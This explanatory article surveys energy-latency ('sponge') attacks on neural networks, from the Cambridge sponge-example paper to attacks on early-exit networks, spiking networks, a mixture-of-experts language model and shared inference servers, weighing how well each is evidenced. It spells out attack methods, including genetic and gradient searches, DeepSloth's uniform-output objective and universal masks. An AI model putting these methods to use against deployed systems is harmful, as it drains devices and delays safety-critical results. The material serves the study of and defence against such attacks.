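# Energy-draining and denial-of-service attacks on machine learning in mobile devices, autonomous vehicles and radar

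## What these attacks are and where the three scenarios come from

An energy-latency attack increases the energy or time a machine-learning system needs to produce an answer. The answer may well be correct, but the attack harms the device and whoever depends on it by draining the battery early or delaying the result until it is no longer useful.

In June 2020, six researchers, most of them at the University of Cambridge, published *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). They found that a neural network can use very different amounts of energy and time on two inputs of the same size, and that an attacker can search for the demanding ones. They called such inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. On the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they suggested that adversaries might use them to drain the batteries of mobile phones, degrade the machine vision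 that self-driving cars rely on, or jam cognitive radar, which uses what it has observed to choose its next waveform, frequency or beam. Schneier on Security reprinted the passage word for word in *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks*.

In their experiments, Shumailov and colleagues ran language models and image classifiers on a server processor, on a desktop graphics card (GPU), and on a program that simulates a custom accelerator chip by counting its operations and memory accesses. In a May 2021 revision of the paper, they added an attack on a live cloud service, Microsoft Azure's translator, and increased its response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Neither version includes measurements on a phone, in a vehicle or on a radar.

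The paper's closest test to a phone ran MobileNet-V2, an image classifier small enough for battery-powered devices, on the server processor and in the simulator. The paper offers even less evidence about cars. Its vision models assign one label to one photograph, whereas a car has to find and follow many objects in a stream of frames, and the best sponge images raised the simulated chip's energy use by only 1 to 3% over ordinary ones. The 2020 text mentions cognitive radar twice, once in recommending that engineers check whether neural networks give jammers a new way to attack and once in a remark about missile targeting. The 2021 revision drops cognitive radar but still mentions a missile with a neural-network target tracker.

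So the scenarios were conjectures based on a mechanism the researchers had demonstrated on other machines, and "might" was the right word in the blog post. Only later work, much of it by other people, can settle whether a phone, a car or a radar is exposed.

### Availability, energy and time

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an answer. Training comes earlier and sets the model's parameters. Nearly everything below concerns inference, because phones and cars do it all day.

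Computer security distinguishes three properties that an attacker can damage: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when secrets leak. Integrity fails when the system gives a wrong answer, as when a doctored 30 mph sign makes a network read 60. Availability fails when the system answers too late or stops running. In their survey *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) credit the Cambridge paper with bringing availability into the study of neural networks, which had until then dealt almost entirely with wrong answers and leaked data. (Attacks on the batteries of mobile computers go back at least to 2004, but they did not work through a neural network.) The distinction matters in practice because the usual warning sign is a fall in accuracy. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*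 that an attack on availability may leave the prediction unchanged, often on purpose, so a monitor that checks only the quality of the answers would miss it.

Gu and colleagues prefer the term "latency attack", while others call the same family of attacks "sponge attacks" or "slowdown attacks". Strictly, a sponge example is an input crafted to maximise the energy or time of inference without being larger than an ordinary input. In sponge poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the model's training so that the finished model uses more energy on every input.

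Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt for one second is one joule, and a chip's energy for a task is

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

where P_static is the power the circuit draws even when idle, P_dynamic the power it draws by switching, and t the duration. A battery stores energy, so energy decides how long a phone lasts. Power decides how hot it gets. An input can raise E by making more of the chip active at once or by keeping it busy for longer, and sponge examples aim at both. The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. When a chip overheats it slows itself down, which lowers the power, but the task then takes so much longer that Shumailov and colleagues saw the total energy go up.

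Latency is the time from one input to its answer, and throughput is the number of answers per second. A server that collects requests into batches can improve its throughput while making each person wait longer. In a car, latency matters most, because detecting a pedestrian a second late may mean hitting them. Throughput also matters, since frames keep coming and a slow frame can delay those behind it.

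To compare attacks, researchers divide the cost of an attacked input by the cost of comparable ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues define this amplification factor as

AF = M(x_adv) / median of M(x₀) over the matched ordinary inputs x₀

where x_adv is the attacker's input and M is whatever one chooses to measure, such as joules, milliseconds or the number of internal steps. The ordinary inputs have to match the attacked one in model, hardware and settings. When the attacker has altered an existing input, the clean original takes the place of the median.

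The factor is useful but easy to misread. Gu and colleagues warn that a large ratio may reflect a tiny baseline, as it does in the Cambridge paper. One of its tasks asks a language model whether a sentence is grammatical. In the June 2020 version, the simulated chip used 4.30 millijoules on an ordinary sentence and 87.11 on the most energy-intensive sponge examples, a factor of about 20. In the 2021 revision, for the same task and input length, the figures were 504.93 and 583.56, a factor of 1.16. The energy added by the attack barely changed, from about 83 millijoules to about 79. The baseline rose, most likely because the first version left out a fixed 500 millijoules or so per inference. The added energy is what matters for a battery, and it is a small addition if the device would have used 500 millijoules anyway. The 6,000-fold slowdown of the Azure translator also starts from a very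 small baseline, a single millisecond, but the resulting six seconds is still a long wait.

### The gap between average and worst-case cost

Sponge examples are possible only because inputs of the same size can take different numbers of operations and memory accesses. Engineers have introduced this variation over years of trying to reduce the average work per input, usually by skipping steps that a particular input does not need.

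Some of the skipping happens in hardware. Many of the values inside a network are zero, and certain accelerator chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros uses more energy. Other skipping happens in the algorithm. A translation model produces its output piece by piece until it generates an end marker, so an input that delays the marker forces extra passes through the network. Shumailov and colleagues compare these attacks to Spectre, the 2018 attack on ordinary processors, which also exploited an optimisation that helped in the typical case. Removing the optimisation prevents the attack, but every input then requires the extra computation that the optimisation would have avoided.

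The maximum damage an attack can do depends on the system it targets. If a chip skips zeros, an attack can at most cancel the saving from skipping them, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note, so a network with few zeros has little to lose. For a machine translator, the maximum is set by the operator's limit on output length, which may be far above the length of a normal sentence. This largely explains why the Cambridge results were much more dramatic for text than for images.

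Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that somebody has proved or exhaustively established. Most papers on these attacks report only the most demanding inputs that a search found, so the true maximum may be higher. Demanding inputs can also occur by chance, so a device that can handle only average inputs is at risk even without an attacker. In every language task that Shumailov and colleagues tried, random strings of characters took more energy than natural sentences because the models break unfamiliar text into many more pieces.

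### One costly input or a flood of requests

In a classical denial-of-service attack on a computer network, the attacker sends so many requests, or such large or malformed ones, that the victim runs out of bandwidth, connections or server capacity. The classical defences are therefore to filter traffic, limit how often anyone can send requests, and buy spare capacity.

An energy-latency attack increases the computation each request requires. The input can be well-formed, normal in size and sent at a normal rate, so a filter that counts requests or bytes lets it through. Gu and colleagues classify it as an algorithmic-complexity attack. Older attacks of this kind include text that forces a pattern-matching routine into an enormous search. The newer attacks target a learned model, where it is much harder to predict which inputs will cause the extra computation.

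The contrast is less clear on a phone or in a car than on a server. Processing one energy-intensive image does not empty a phone's battery, so an attacker needs either inputs that each use an enormous amount of energy or many inputs, which begins to resemble a flood. In a car, the attacker does not have to send inputs repeatedly, because the camera captures frames continuously and a pattern fixed to a roadside wall appears in every frame while the wall is in view.

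### What the attacker controls and knows

The simplest thing for an attacker to control is an input file, such as a picture, recording or piece of text that the victim's software will process. The attacker can set every pixel of a picture exactly. Attackers have less control over a scene in front of a camera, because a printed patch or projected image has to keep its effect after the lens, weather and viewing angle have altered it. To attack a radar, they have to transmit a radio signal, which reaches the neural network only after the receiver has processed it. If cars share what they detect with one another, an attacker can also send them false messages. Finally, an attacker may be able to alter the model itself by tampering with its training data or stored parameters, and the effect can stay with the device long after the attacker has gone.

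Research has not covered these routes evenly. Gu and colleagues list seven delivery channels, with published examples of each, but none is a radio signal aimed at a radar. They also stress that a tenfold slowdown caused by a projector and one caused by a text query to a public service are not equally practical threats. Comparisons of amplification factors therefore need to account for how each attack is delivered.

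What the attacker knows matters almost as much. In a white-box attack he has the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate which small changes to an input will increase the activity inside the network. In a black-box attack he can only send queries and watch what happens. A stopwatch may be enough: Shumailov and colleagues kept a pool of candidate inputs, timed the model on each, retained the slowest tenth, recombined and mutated them, and repeated. This takes patience, and their experiments and tests on Azure used around 200,000 queries. (Grey-box attacks, with the architecture known and the parameters unknown, fall in between.)

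The third scenario in the Cambridge paper is a blind attacker, who can't look inside the target or measure anything and has to reuse inputs that worked on another model. Sentences that Shumailov and colleagues evolved against one English-to-German translator multiplied its energy use on a GPU by about 41. When they passed sentences evolved against that translator to three others, with no further search, energy use rose by a factor of only 1.75 to 2.81.

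This result is sobering for the three scenarios because an attacker does not get energy readings from a stranger's phone, and certainly not from a hostile radar. However, an attacker can buy the same model of phone, and perhaps the same model of car, and develop the attack on that. They are much less likely to be able to do this with a military radar.

### Three questions for each scenario

An amplification factor measured in a laboratory does not by itself show that a device will fail. Failure in each scenario also depends on whether an attacker can deliver the input, whether the added energy use or computing time is large enough to matter, and whether the device lacks a limit that would stop the attack.

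Delivery means the whole route from the attacker to the model. A file that works when a researcher loads it directly into a model may lose its effect when a messaging app compresses it, and a pattern that works as a file may fail when printed on a poster. On a radar, the signal first has to get through processing that engineers designed to deal with hostile transmissions.

How much extra energy or time an attack must use up to do harm depends on the victim. For a phone, it depends on the model's share of battery use, because doubling a small share changes little. For a car or a radar, it depends on slack, the time between a result's arrival and its deadline. A vision system that normally finishes in a third of the time available can run at half speed and still meet its deadlines. Gu and colleagues add that the attacked stage is only part of a longer chain, so even a very large slowdown in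 that stage may slow the whole chain only modestly.

Shumailov and colleagues proposed limiting the time or energy a device can spend on each inference. The maker measures how much ordinary inputs use before release and sets a threshold, and the device abandons any inference that exceeds it, so a sponge example only produces an error message. They thought this would often be enough against battery drain, but not for a self-driving car, which still needs a view of the road when an inference is abandoned. Such a system, they argued, has to meet its deadlines even on the inputs that take longest to process, and may also need a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane while it alerts the driver. An attacker who can trigger that fallback can still stop the car.

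## How an input raises the energy a neural network uses

An input can change only some of the quantities that determine a chip's energy use, which is the sum of static and dynamic power multiplied by time. Dynamic power comes from charging and discharging the circuit, and Shumailov and colleagues write it as

P_dynamic = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuit that is active, C its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Sponge examples directly raise α and the duration t. Temperature and clock frequency follow indirectly, since a hot chip leaks more current, which adds to its static power, and may slow its clock. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that attackers could exploit heat and throttling too, but they did not pursue this.

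An attacker can do little to prolong an image classifier's computation, because the classifier usually crops or rescales every picture to one fixed size and passes it through the same layers in the same order. Attacks on image models therefore try to reduce the energy that some chips save by skipping multiplications by zero within each layer.

### A small layer worked by hand

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In image models, this function is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(x) = max(0, x)). Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's outputs, called activations, that are zero, and density is the share that are nonzero.

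Take a strip of three pixels a, b and c, with brightness from 0 to 10, and a layer of four neurons that respond to edges:

- h₁ = ReLU(a − b + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a + 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(b − c + 1)
- h₄ = ReLU(c − b + 1)

A strip with strong contrast, (9, 2, 6), gives the sums 8, −6, −3 and 5, so the activations are 8, 0, 0 and 5. A second layer of three neurons, each with one weight per activation, requires 12 multiplications, but six of them multiply a weight by zero. A zero-skipping chip performs only the other six and does not need to fetch the weights for the six it skips.

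Fetching less from memory saves far more energy than multiplying less. In the program that Shumailov and colleagues wrote to simulate such a chip, reading one number from main memory costs 1,950 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and one multiplication costs 3.7. Suppose every weight and every non-zero activation has to come from main memory. The second layer then makes 8 reads and 6 multiplications, which takes about 15.6 nanojoules. (Real chips keep many numbers closer to hand and pay less.)

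For a flat grey strip, (5, 5, 5), the differences between pixels are zero, so only the bias of 1 remains and all four activations are 1. The second layer then needs 16 reads and 12 multiplications, which use about 31.2 nanojoules. That is twice the energy it used for the other strip, although the grey strip is no larger and has no unusual pixels.

Neither strip contains a zero pixel, so the first layer performs the same 11 reads and 8 multiplications for both. Including these operations lowers the factor for the whole network to about 1.4. Once all four activations are non-zero, no input can make the second layer use more energy.

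Zeros are common in real networks. *Energy-Efficient ConvNets Through Approximate Computing* (2016) reports that they made up 50 to 90% of the values entering the layers of its example networks, depending on how coarsely the hardware rounded its numbers. An attacker can remove zeros only if the network produces them. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative sums without making them zero, and the simulated energy rose close to its maximum on ordinary inputs.

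### Hardware that does not skip zeros

The chip also has to skip the zeros. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary GPU code generally does not, and multiplies by zero as it would by any other number. This is reasonable because checking every value in software often takes longer than the multiplication. Dedicated hardware can flag an upcoming zero and keep the multiplier from switching.

*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) reports that Nvidia's A100 GPU can speed up a layer in which two of every four weights are zero. Because weights stay the same from one input to the next, no input can undo that saving. The paper also cites software that skips zero activations on ordinary processors, and neural processors in phones that skip them in hardware. Whether a device is exposed therefore depends on its chip and software,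 not just on the network it runs.

On hardware that does not skip multiplications by zero, a denser input may still use slightly more energy, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. The number of steps is the same either way, and the difference in energy is small enough to be hard to measure.

### Two ways to search for sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues searched for energy-intensive images with two methods, one of which was the genetic algorithm they also used on text. This algorithm repeatedly recombines and mutates the best tenth of a pool of inputs. For images, a random mask determines which of two parents supplies each pixel of the child. An attacker who knows the model can score each image by the number of operations it causes instead of by how long the model takes to process it.

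The researchers had to adjust the algorithm before it worked well on images. Unrestricted mutation pushed the images towards random noise, which contains few of the features a classifier responds to and so produces many zeros. They therefore altered only 1% of the pixels at a time. They also kept images from at least 20 classes in the pool, because density varies from class to class.

Their other search requires the model's parameters. It uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to adjust all the pixels together so as to minimise

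−Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l, ‖a_l‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the sum runs over all layers. Because of the minus sign, minimising this expression makes the activations larger.

However, a layer can have larger activations and also more zeros. In the worked example, the contrasting strip's activations (8, 0, 0, 5) have a norm of about 9.4, and the grey strip's (1, 1, 1, 1) have a norm of 2. So for that layer the objective favours the strip that uses half the energy. The objective probably uses the norm anyway because a count of non-zero values changes only in whole steps and is flat in between, so an optimiser has no slope to follow.

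*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) documents the same mismatch in a different setting. When its researchers used this objective to tamper with a model's training, the activations grew but the share of non-zero ones did not. They replaced it with a smooth approximation of the count, which adds up

φ² / (φ² + σ)

over all activations φ, with σ very small. Each term is 0 for a zero and nearly 1 for anything clearly above zero. With σ = 0.0001, the contrasting strip scores about 2 and the grey strip about 4, which is the right order.

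### What the searches achieved on image models

In the 2021 version of their paper, Shumailov and colleagues ran both searches on seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the simulated energy used to process an ordinary photograph and the change for each kind of sponge image, calculated from their figures. The last column shows how much the energy would increase if the chip could skip nothing.

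| Model | Ordinary photograph | Genetic search | Gradient search | No zeros left to skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 mJ | +0.1% | +3.1% | +15% |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 mJ | +0.2% | +2.6% | +19% |
| ResNet-101 | 253.0 mJ | +0.5% | +2.2% | +19% |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 mJ | +1.6% | +3.6% | +32% |
| DenseNet-161 | 282.3 mJ | +1.7% | +2.2% | +41% |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 mJ | +2.1% | +1.2% | +34% |
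| MobileNet-V2 | 85.1 mJ | −0.7% | +2.9% | +22% |

The genetic search barely raised energy use on the three ResNets. On ResNet-18, the increase was 0.07 millijoules, while the energy used on photographs had a standard deviation of 0.5 millijoules. MobileNet-V2, the only model tested that was designed for battery-powered devices, used slightly less energy on the search's images than on photographs.

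Shumailov and colleagues worked out which of a model's internal values are zero for every possible image, and used this to calculate the highest density (share of nonzero values) the model could reach. For DenseNet-121 the maximum was 82.9%. Ordinary photographs already reached 80.4%, so an attack could add at most 2.5 percentage points. The gradient search added 2.2, reaching 82.6%.

These figures are simulated, and measurements on real processors were harder to obtain. On a server processor, MobileNet-V2 used 1.5% more energy on sponge images, and it took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image to tell them apart reliably. The baseline for the 1.5% is unclear. The researchers give "more than 7%" as the matching figure for the simulator, which is that large only when sponge images are compared with random noise, so the increase over photographs may have been less than 1.5%. On the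 GPU, readings varied by more than 15%, which hid any effect.

Random noise used less energy than photographs on every model, whereas random text makes a language model use more energy than ordinary text does. Some photographs use more energy than others without any tampering. On ResNet-18, the classes with the densest activations included greenhouses and howler monkeys, and those with the sparsest included wings and spotlights. An attacker could send many unaltered pictures from the densest classes, though the extra energy per picture would again be small.

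### Plain images do nearly as well

Müller and Quiring noticed that the images produced by both searches, like the densest photographs in ImageNet, had large areas of uniform colour. Their explanation is essentially the same as for the grey strip, applied to larger areas. The early layers of an image classifier are convolutions, which slide small filters over the picture and respond to patterns such as edges. A uniform area contains no pattern, so the responses cluster tightly around zero.

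The next step in these networks is usually batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each filter's responses by constants learned in training. A response x comes out positive, and so survives the ReLU, if it exceeds the threshold

θ = μ − β√(v + ε) / γ

where μ and v are the mean and variance recorded during training, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In common networks θ is more often negative than positive. A tight cluster around zero therefore tends to land above the threshold as a whole, whereas the widely spread responses to a busy picture fall on both sides of it.

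To test this, Müller and Quiring made nearly flat images by drawing every pixel at random around one brightness, with a standard deviation of 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. (A perfectly flat image would also work, but a defender could easily spot the same image arriving repeatedly.) On ResNet-18, 59.2% of ReLU outputs were non-zero for photographs, 66.8% for images from the genetic search, 67.2% for those from the gradient search and 71.0% for the nearly flat images. The nearly flat images produced a higher share of non-zero outputs than both searches on three of the seven models, including MobileNet-V2, and came within three percentage points of the better search on the other four.

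Flat images also took practically no time to make, while the searches took 23 to 136 minutes per image. Since a flat image works on all of these models for the same reason, the attacker hardly needs to know which one the victim runs. This makes the attack much easier to carry out, but not much stronger. Müller and Quiring measured density but did not convert it to energy. In the Cambridge simulation of ResNet-18, a rise in density of about 9 percentage points went with 3.1% more energy, so the 12 points that flat images add might raise energy use by around 4%.

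Müller and Quiring give two reasons, both in how these networks are built, why it is hard to increase the effect further. The filters in the first layers respond to different patterns, so no single image can make them all fire. An image's influence on the activations also fades with depth, which fits the Cambridge finding that most of the effect comes in the first few layers. They do not claim to have proved that no better method exists.

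### The failed reproduction

te Lintelo and colleagues considered using the Cambridge images as a baseline for their own attack, which alters a model's stored parameters instead of its inputs. They decided against it because, they write, the complete code was not public and they had failed to reproduce the results. They also put the original gain on image classifiers at no more than 3%. That is their summary of the Cambridge figures, and they do not report a measurement of their own. Nor do they say which models they tried or how far short they fell, so it is hard to know how much weight the failure deserves.

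The small size of the effect may be the reason, since a gain of one or two per cent can disappear with a different starting image or a search that stops early. The gradient search's objective is another possible reason, because it rewards large activations and reduces the number of zeros only as a side effect. The test images may also have mattered. The classifiers te Lintelo and colleagues studied took images of only 32 or 64 pixels a side, so if they tried the Cambridge searches on those, their test was rather different from the original. The simulator was probably not the obstacle, because Shumailov and colleagues released it and te Lintelo and colleagues used an extended version for their own measurements.

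Müller and Quiring reproduced the results more closely. They rewrote both searches from the published description and ran them on the same seven classifiers, and their average densities came within 0.04 of the original ones. But the gain over ordinary photographs differed a good deal. On ResNet-18, the Cambridge genetic search had raised the density by only 0.3 percentage points, while the rewritten one raised it by 7.6.

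Two groups have found that crafted images reduce the number of zeros in these networks. The estimated increase in energy use is only a few per cent, and that estimate still comes mainly from one simulator.

### Networks that compute with spikes

Energy use depends much more directly on the input in a spiking neural network, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, called spikes, instead of numbers. Each neuron has an internal potential that rises when spikes arrive and leaks away in between. When the potential crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to every neuron it connects to. Chips built for these networks, such as Intel's Loihi, do almost no computation where there are no spikes, which makes them attractive for always-on, battery-powered sensors.

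The usual measure of cost is the synaptic operation: one spike arriving over one connection. A neuron with 100 outgoing connections that fires ten times causes 1,000 of them. On the first version of Loihi each takes 23.6 picojoules, so the energy of an inference is roughly

E ≈ (number of synaptic operations) × 23.6 pJ

An attacker who makes the neurons fire more often raises this number directly. An earlier attack, SpikeAttack, multiplied the number of spikes by about 1.7 to 2.5 on ordinary images converted into spikes. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026), Raptis and Stratigopoulos instead used the kind of data that spiking networks are meant for. This data consisted of recordings from event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel, and simulated output from a silicon cochlea, which turns sound into spikes. Their three networks recognised handwritten digits,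 spoken digits and hand gestures.

Their stronger attack uses full knowledge of the network to compute a separate set of changes for each input. It pushes every neuron towards firing at every time step. To preserve the prediction, it also rewards spikes for the class the network originally predicted. The attack raised the number of synaptic operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and the predicted class stayed the same for at least 98% of inputs.

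This attack is too slow to use on a live sensor. Finding the best changes to one gesture recording of about 1.5 seconds took four minutes on an Nvidia A100. Raptis and Stratigopoulos treat the attack as an upper bound on the effect an input can have.

Their more practical attack uses a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern computed in advance that works on many different inputs. They built it in about a minute from ten examples per class. The pattern is a mask that marks certain positions in space and time, and at each of them it adds a spike if there was none and removes it if there was one. The table gives the estimated energy per inference, with the factor by which synaptic operations rose in brackets. (The factors are averages over individual inputs, so they do not exactly equal the ratios of the energies.)

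| Task | Ordinary input | Separate changes for each input | Universal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.40 mJ | 5.06 mJ (1.50) | 4.04 mJ (1.19) |
| Spoken digits | 0.059 mJ | 0.093 mJ (1.61) | 0.073 mJ (1.24) |
| Hand gestures | 8.98 mJ | 22.22 mJ (2.60) | 9.79 mJ (1.09) |

The mask makes the attack weaker and somewhat easier to detect. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 90.2% on handwritten digits, from 76.2% to 65.8% on spoken digits and from 86.7% to 81.1% on gestures, which an operator who tracks accuracy might notice.

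Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that an attacker could deliver the mask through a tampered sensor driver, stuck pixels, a fixed light in the camera's view or a constant sound. They tested none of these and applied the mask in software. The driver seems the most plausible, since it can change the data in any way. An event camera responds only to changes in brightness, so a light would probably have to flicker in the mask's exact pattern, synchronized with the start of each recording.

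The energies in the table are estimates. Raptis and Stratigopoulos counted synaptic operations and multiplied the count by 23.6 picojoules, leaving measurement on the chip to future work. Their estimate omits static power and the energy the chip spends updating each neuron's potential. Both would add to the energy used with and without the attack, so the attack would probably increase a real chip's energy use by a smaller factor than the table shows.

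For a gesture sensor that runs one inference per second, the universal mask would waste an estimated 70 joules a day, or 7 watt-hours over a year. This would raise the network's energy use by 9%. If only inference drew on the battery, a charge that normally lasts 100 days would last about 92.

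## How an input prolongs the work of networks that decide when to stop

The image classifiers in the Cambridge tests run every layer on every picture, so crafted images added little to their energy use. Other networks do more work on some inputs than on others. Some stop as soon as an intermediate answer looks reliable, some skip layers or parts of a picture, and those that write text continue until they produce an end marker. An attacker who can delay the stopping point can increase energy use by much more than a few per cent.

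### Early exit

In a deep network, the later layers mostly correct mistakes that the earlier ones make on difficult inputs, so an easy picture does not need them. An early-exit network has small classifiers attached at several depths. After each block of layers, a classifier gives a probability for every class, and the network compares the highest probability, called its confidence, with a threshold. If the confidence is above the threshold, the network returns that class and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, it runs the next block. Some designs replace confidence with entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The maker uses test data to choose the threshold, because raising it lets fewer mistakes through but saves less computation.

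Take a network of four blocks that each cost one unit of computation, with an exit after each block and a threshold of 0.9. Suppose half of all ordinary pictures leave at the first exit, 25% at the second, 15% at the third and 10% at the last. The average cost is

0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.85 units

instead of 4. The table follows one easy picture of a cat before and after an attacker alters it.

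| Exit | Computation so far | Confidence, original picture | Confidence, altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 0.95, stops here | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2 units | – | 0.52 |
| 3 | 3 units | – | 0.47 |
| 4 | 4 units | – | 0.60, no layers left |

The altered picture costs four times as much, and the network may still label it a cat. If the attacker alters every picture, the average rises from 1.85 units to 4, a factor of 2.16. It cannot rise further, because nothing is left to run after the fourth block. The attack adds 2.15 units per picture, exactly the amount that early exit had saved. In general, if a network uses a share s of its full computation on ordinary inputs, an attack can multiply the average by at most 1/s. (The extra classifiers need some computation too, so under attack the network may use slightly more than it would have without early exits.)

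### ILFO and DeepSloth

*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) presented the first attack on networks of this general kind. It targeted adaptive networks, which switch off parts of themselves when an input does not seem to need them. The attack used the network's intermediate outputs to estimate how much energy an input would take, and searched for small changes to the picture that raised the estimate. At best, it restored all of the computation that the network had been saving.

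Later that year, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked early-exit networks with a method called DeepSloth. They found that ordinary adversarial examples, which make a network mislabel a picture, did not slow these networks much and often sped them up, because a mislabelled picture usually gets its wrong label with high confidence and so stops early. They measured a network's efficacy on a scale that is near 1 when most inputs stop very early and 0 when every input runs to the end. One ordinary adversarial attack raised the efficacy of a network based on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, from 0.77 to 0.85.

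DeepSloth instead pushes all the intermediate classifiers towards giving every class the same probability, for example 0.1 each when there are ten classes. It looks for a change v to the picture x that minimises

Σ L(F_i(x + v), u)

where F_i is the output of exit i, u is the uniform distribution, L is the cross-entropy (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), and the sum runs over the intermediate exits. No pixel may change by more than 3% of its range. A uniform output has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so it defeats both kinds of threshold.

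The attack cut efficacy by 90 to 100%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the VGG-16 network's efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Its accuracy also fell, from 88% to 13%, which an operator would surely notice. Hong and colleagues also tried a variant that nudged the exits slightly towards the correct label, which kept accuracy at 81% while reducing efficacy to 0.02.

These results assume an attacker who knows the whole model and computes a separate change for each picture. A single fixed pattern for all pictures lowered efficacy by only 3 to 21%. Changes computed on one design did not always work on another. Those computed on MSDNet, a network designed from the start for early exits, lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but those computed on VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.87. An attacker also has to get the altered pictures into the system. Hong and colleagues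 give the example of a compromised camera, but someone who controls the camera can usually do more harm than slowing the network down.

### The same delay, two very different factors

Some devices run only the first part of an early-exit network and send the input to a server when confidence at the first exit is low. Hong and colleagues estimated that a round trip to a nearby Amazon server takes about 11 milliseconds. With MSDNet split this way, the device sent the server 5% of the pictures from CIFAR-10 and 67% of those from Tiny ImageNet, which is a harder collection. The average latency was therefore about 0.5 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on Tiny ImageNet.

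DeepSloth made the device send 96% and 99.97% of the pictures, and the average time rose to about 11 milliseconds on both datasets. That is about 22 times the average for ordinary inputs on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet. In both cases, the attacked system is about as slow as if the device had no model of its own. The factor is larger on CIFAR-10 only because the split had worked better on its easier pictures.

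The paper's abstract gives the amplification as 1.5 to 5 times, which is neither of these ratios. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues explain that this figure compares the added latency with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker takes to alter each picture. It is a sensible measure of the attacker's effort, but the device's owner cannot tell from it how much slower the device has become.

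### Other networks that skip work

The survey covers many later attacks on the same principle. Some vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares, save computation by dropping the squares that seem uninformative. The SlowFormer attack pushes these networks towards their maximum computation with one fixed patch covering as little as 2% of the picture. Such a patch might be easier to place in front of a camera than a change to every pixel. Another attack, DeSparsify, makes such networks keep every square, which raises the number of operations by 44 to 100% without changing the prediction.

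EREBA, which needs no access to the model's internals, raised energy use by up to 2,000%, or 21-fold. If an input can use no more energy than a full run of the network, the ordinary input used for comparison must have needed less than a twentieth of that energy, so this figure probably comes from an exceptional input.

The 1/s limit does not cover every slowdown. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token (a short piece of text) to a few of its subnetworks, which are often spread over several chips. In RepetitionCurse, a prompt that repeats the same token sends everything to the same few subnetworks, so their chips become a bottleneck while the others sit idle. Latency on the language model Mixtral-8x7B roughly tripled, although the model did not need more operations per token.

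### Devices that share a server

When many devices send their uncertain inputs to one server, an attack through some of them can delay the others. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this on EdgeBoost, a published system with a small classifier on the device and a large one on a server. (Zonghua Gu is also the first author of the survey.) The device answers by itself if its two highest probabilities differ by at least 0.72, and otherwise sends the picture to the server. Its model takes 1.30 milliseconds per picture on an Nvidia Jetson board, while the server's takes 27.4 milliseconds on an A100.

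When the attacker had full knowledge of the small model, the attack raised the share of pictures sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. The average computing time per picture roughly doubled, from 13.9 to 28.7 milliseconds.

The effect on other users depends on how busy the server already was. Working on one picture at a time, it can handle about 36.5 per second. Fifty clients that each classify one picture per second normally send it 23, or 63% of its capacity. If 25 of the clients alter their pictures, the load reaches 100%, although no client classifies more pictures than before. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is

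W = ρ / (μ × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of capacity in use and μ the number of requests the server can handle per second. At 63% the wait is about 47 milliseconds. At 93%, the load when 40% of the clients are hostile, it is about 360, and as ρ approaches 1 it grows without limit.

Real queues have a maximum length, and Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues used their measured service times to simulate one that holds 64 requests. The server rejects requests that do not fit. Without the attack, 99% of honest clients' requests finished within 166 milliseconds. With half the clients hostile, that limit rose to 1,737 milliseconds, 10.46 times as long. Working through a full queue takes 64 × 27.4 milliseconds, or 1.75 seconds, so the length of the queue largely determines the delay under attack.

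The slowdown factor here also depends on the delay without an attack. When the researchers changed the timing of the requests, for example by having all clients send at the same moment, the delay under attack stayed between 1.64 and 1.74 seconds, but the delay without an attack ranged from 133 to 757 milliseconds. The attack therefore increased the delay by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8.

Weaker attackers also did fairly well. One who could see only whether a picture had gone to the server, and tried up to 30 random alterations of each, got 88.5% of the pictures sent. With a single fixed pattern, 79% were sent. An attacker who can choose the pictures does not need to alter any, because almost half of the ordinary ones go to the server anyway.

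The scenario requires the attacker to control a large share of the clients on a server that is already fairly busy. Such an attacker could also send more requests, although a limit on requests would catch that. The study left out network delays. It also fed the altered pictures in as files, so it does not show that the attack would work through a camera.

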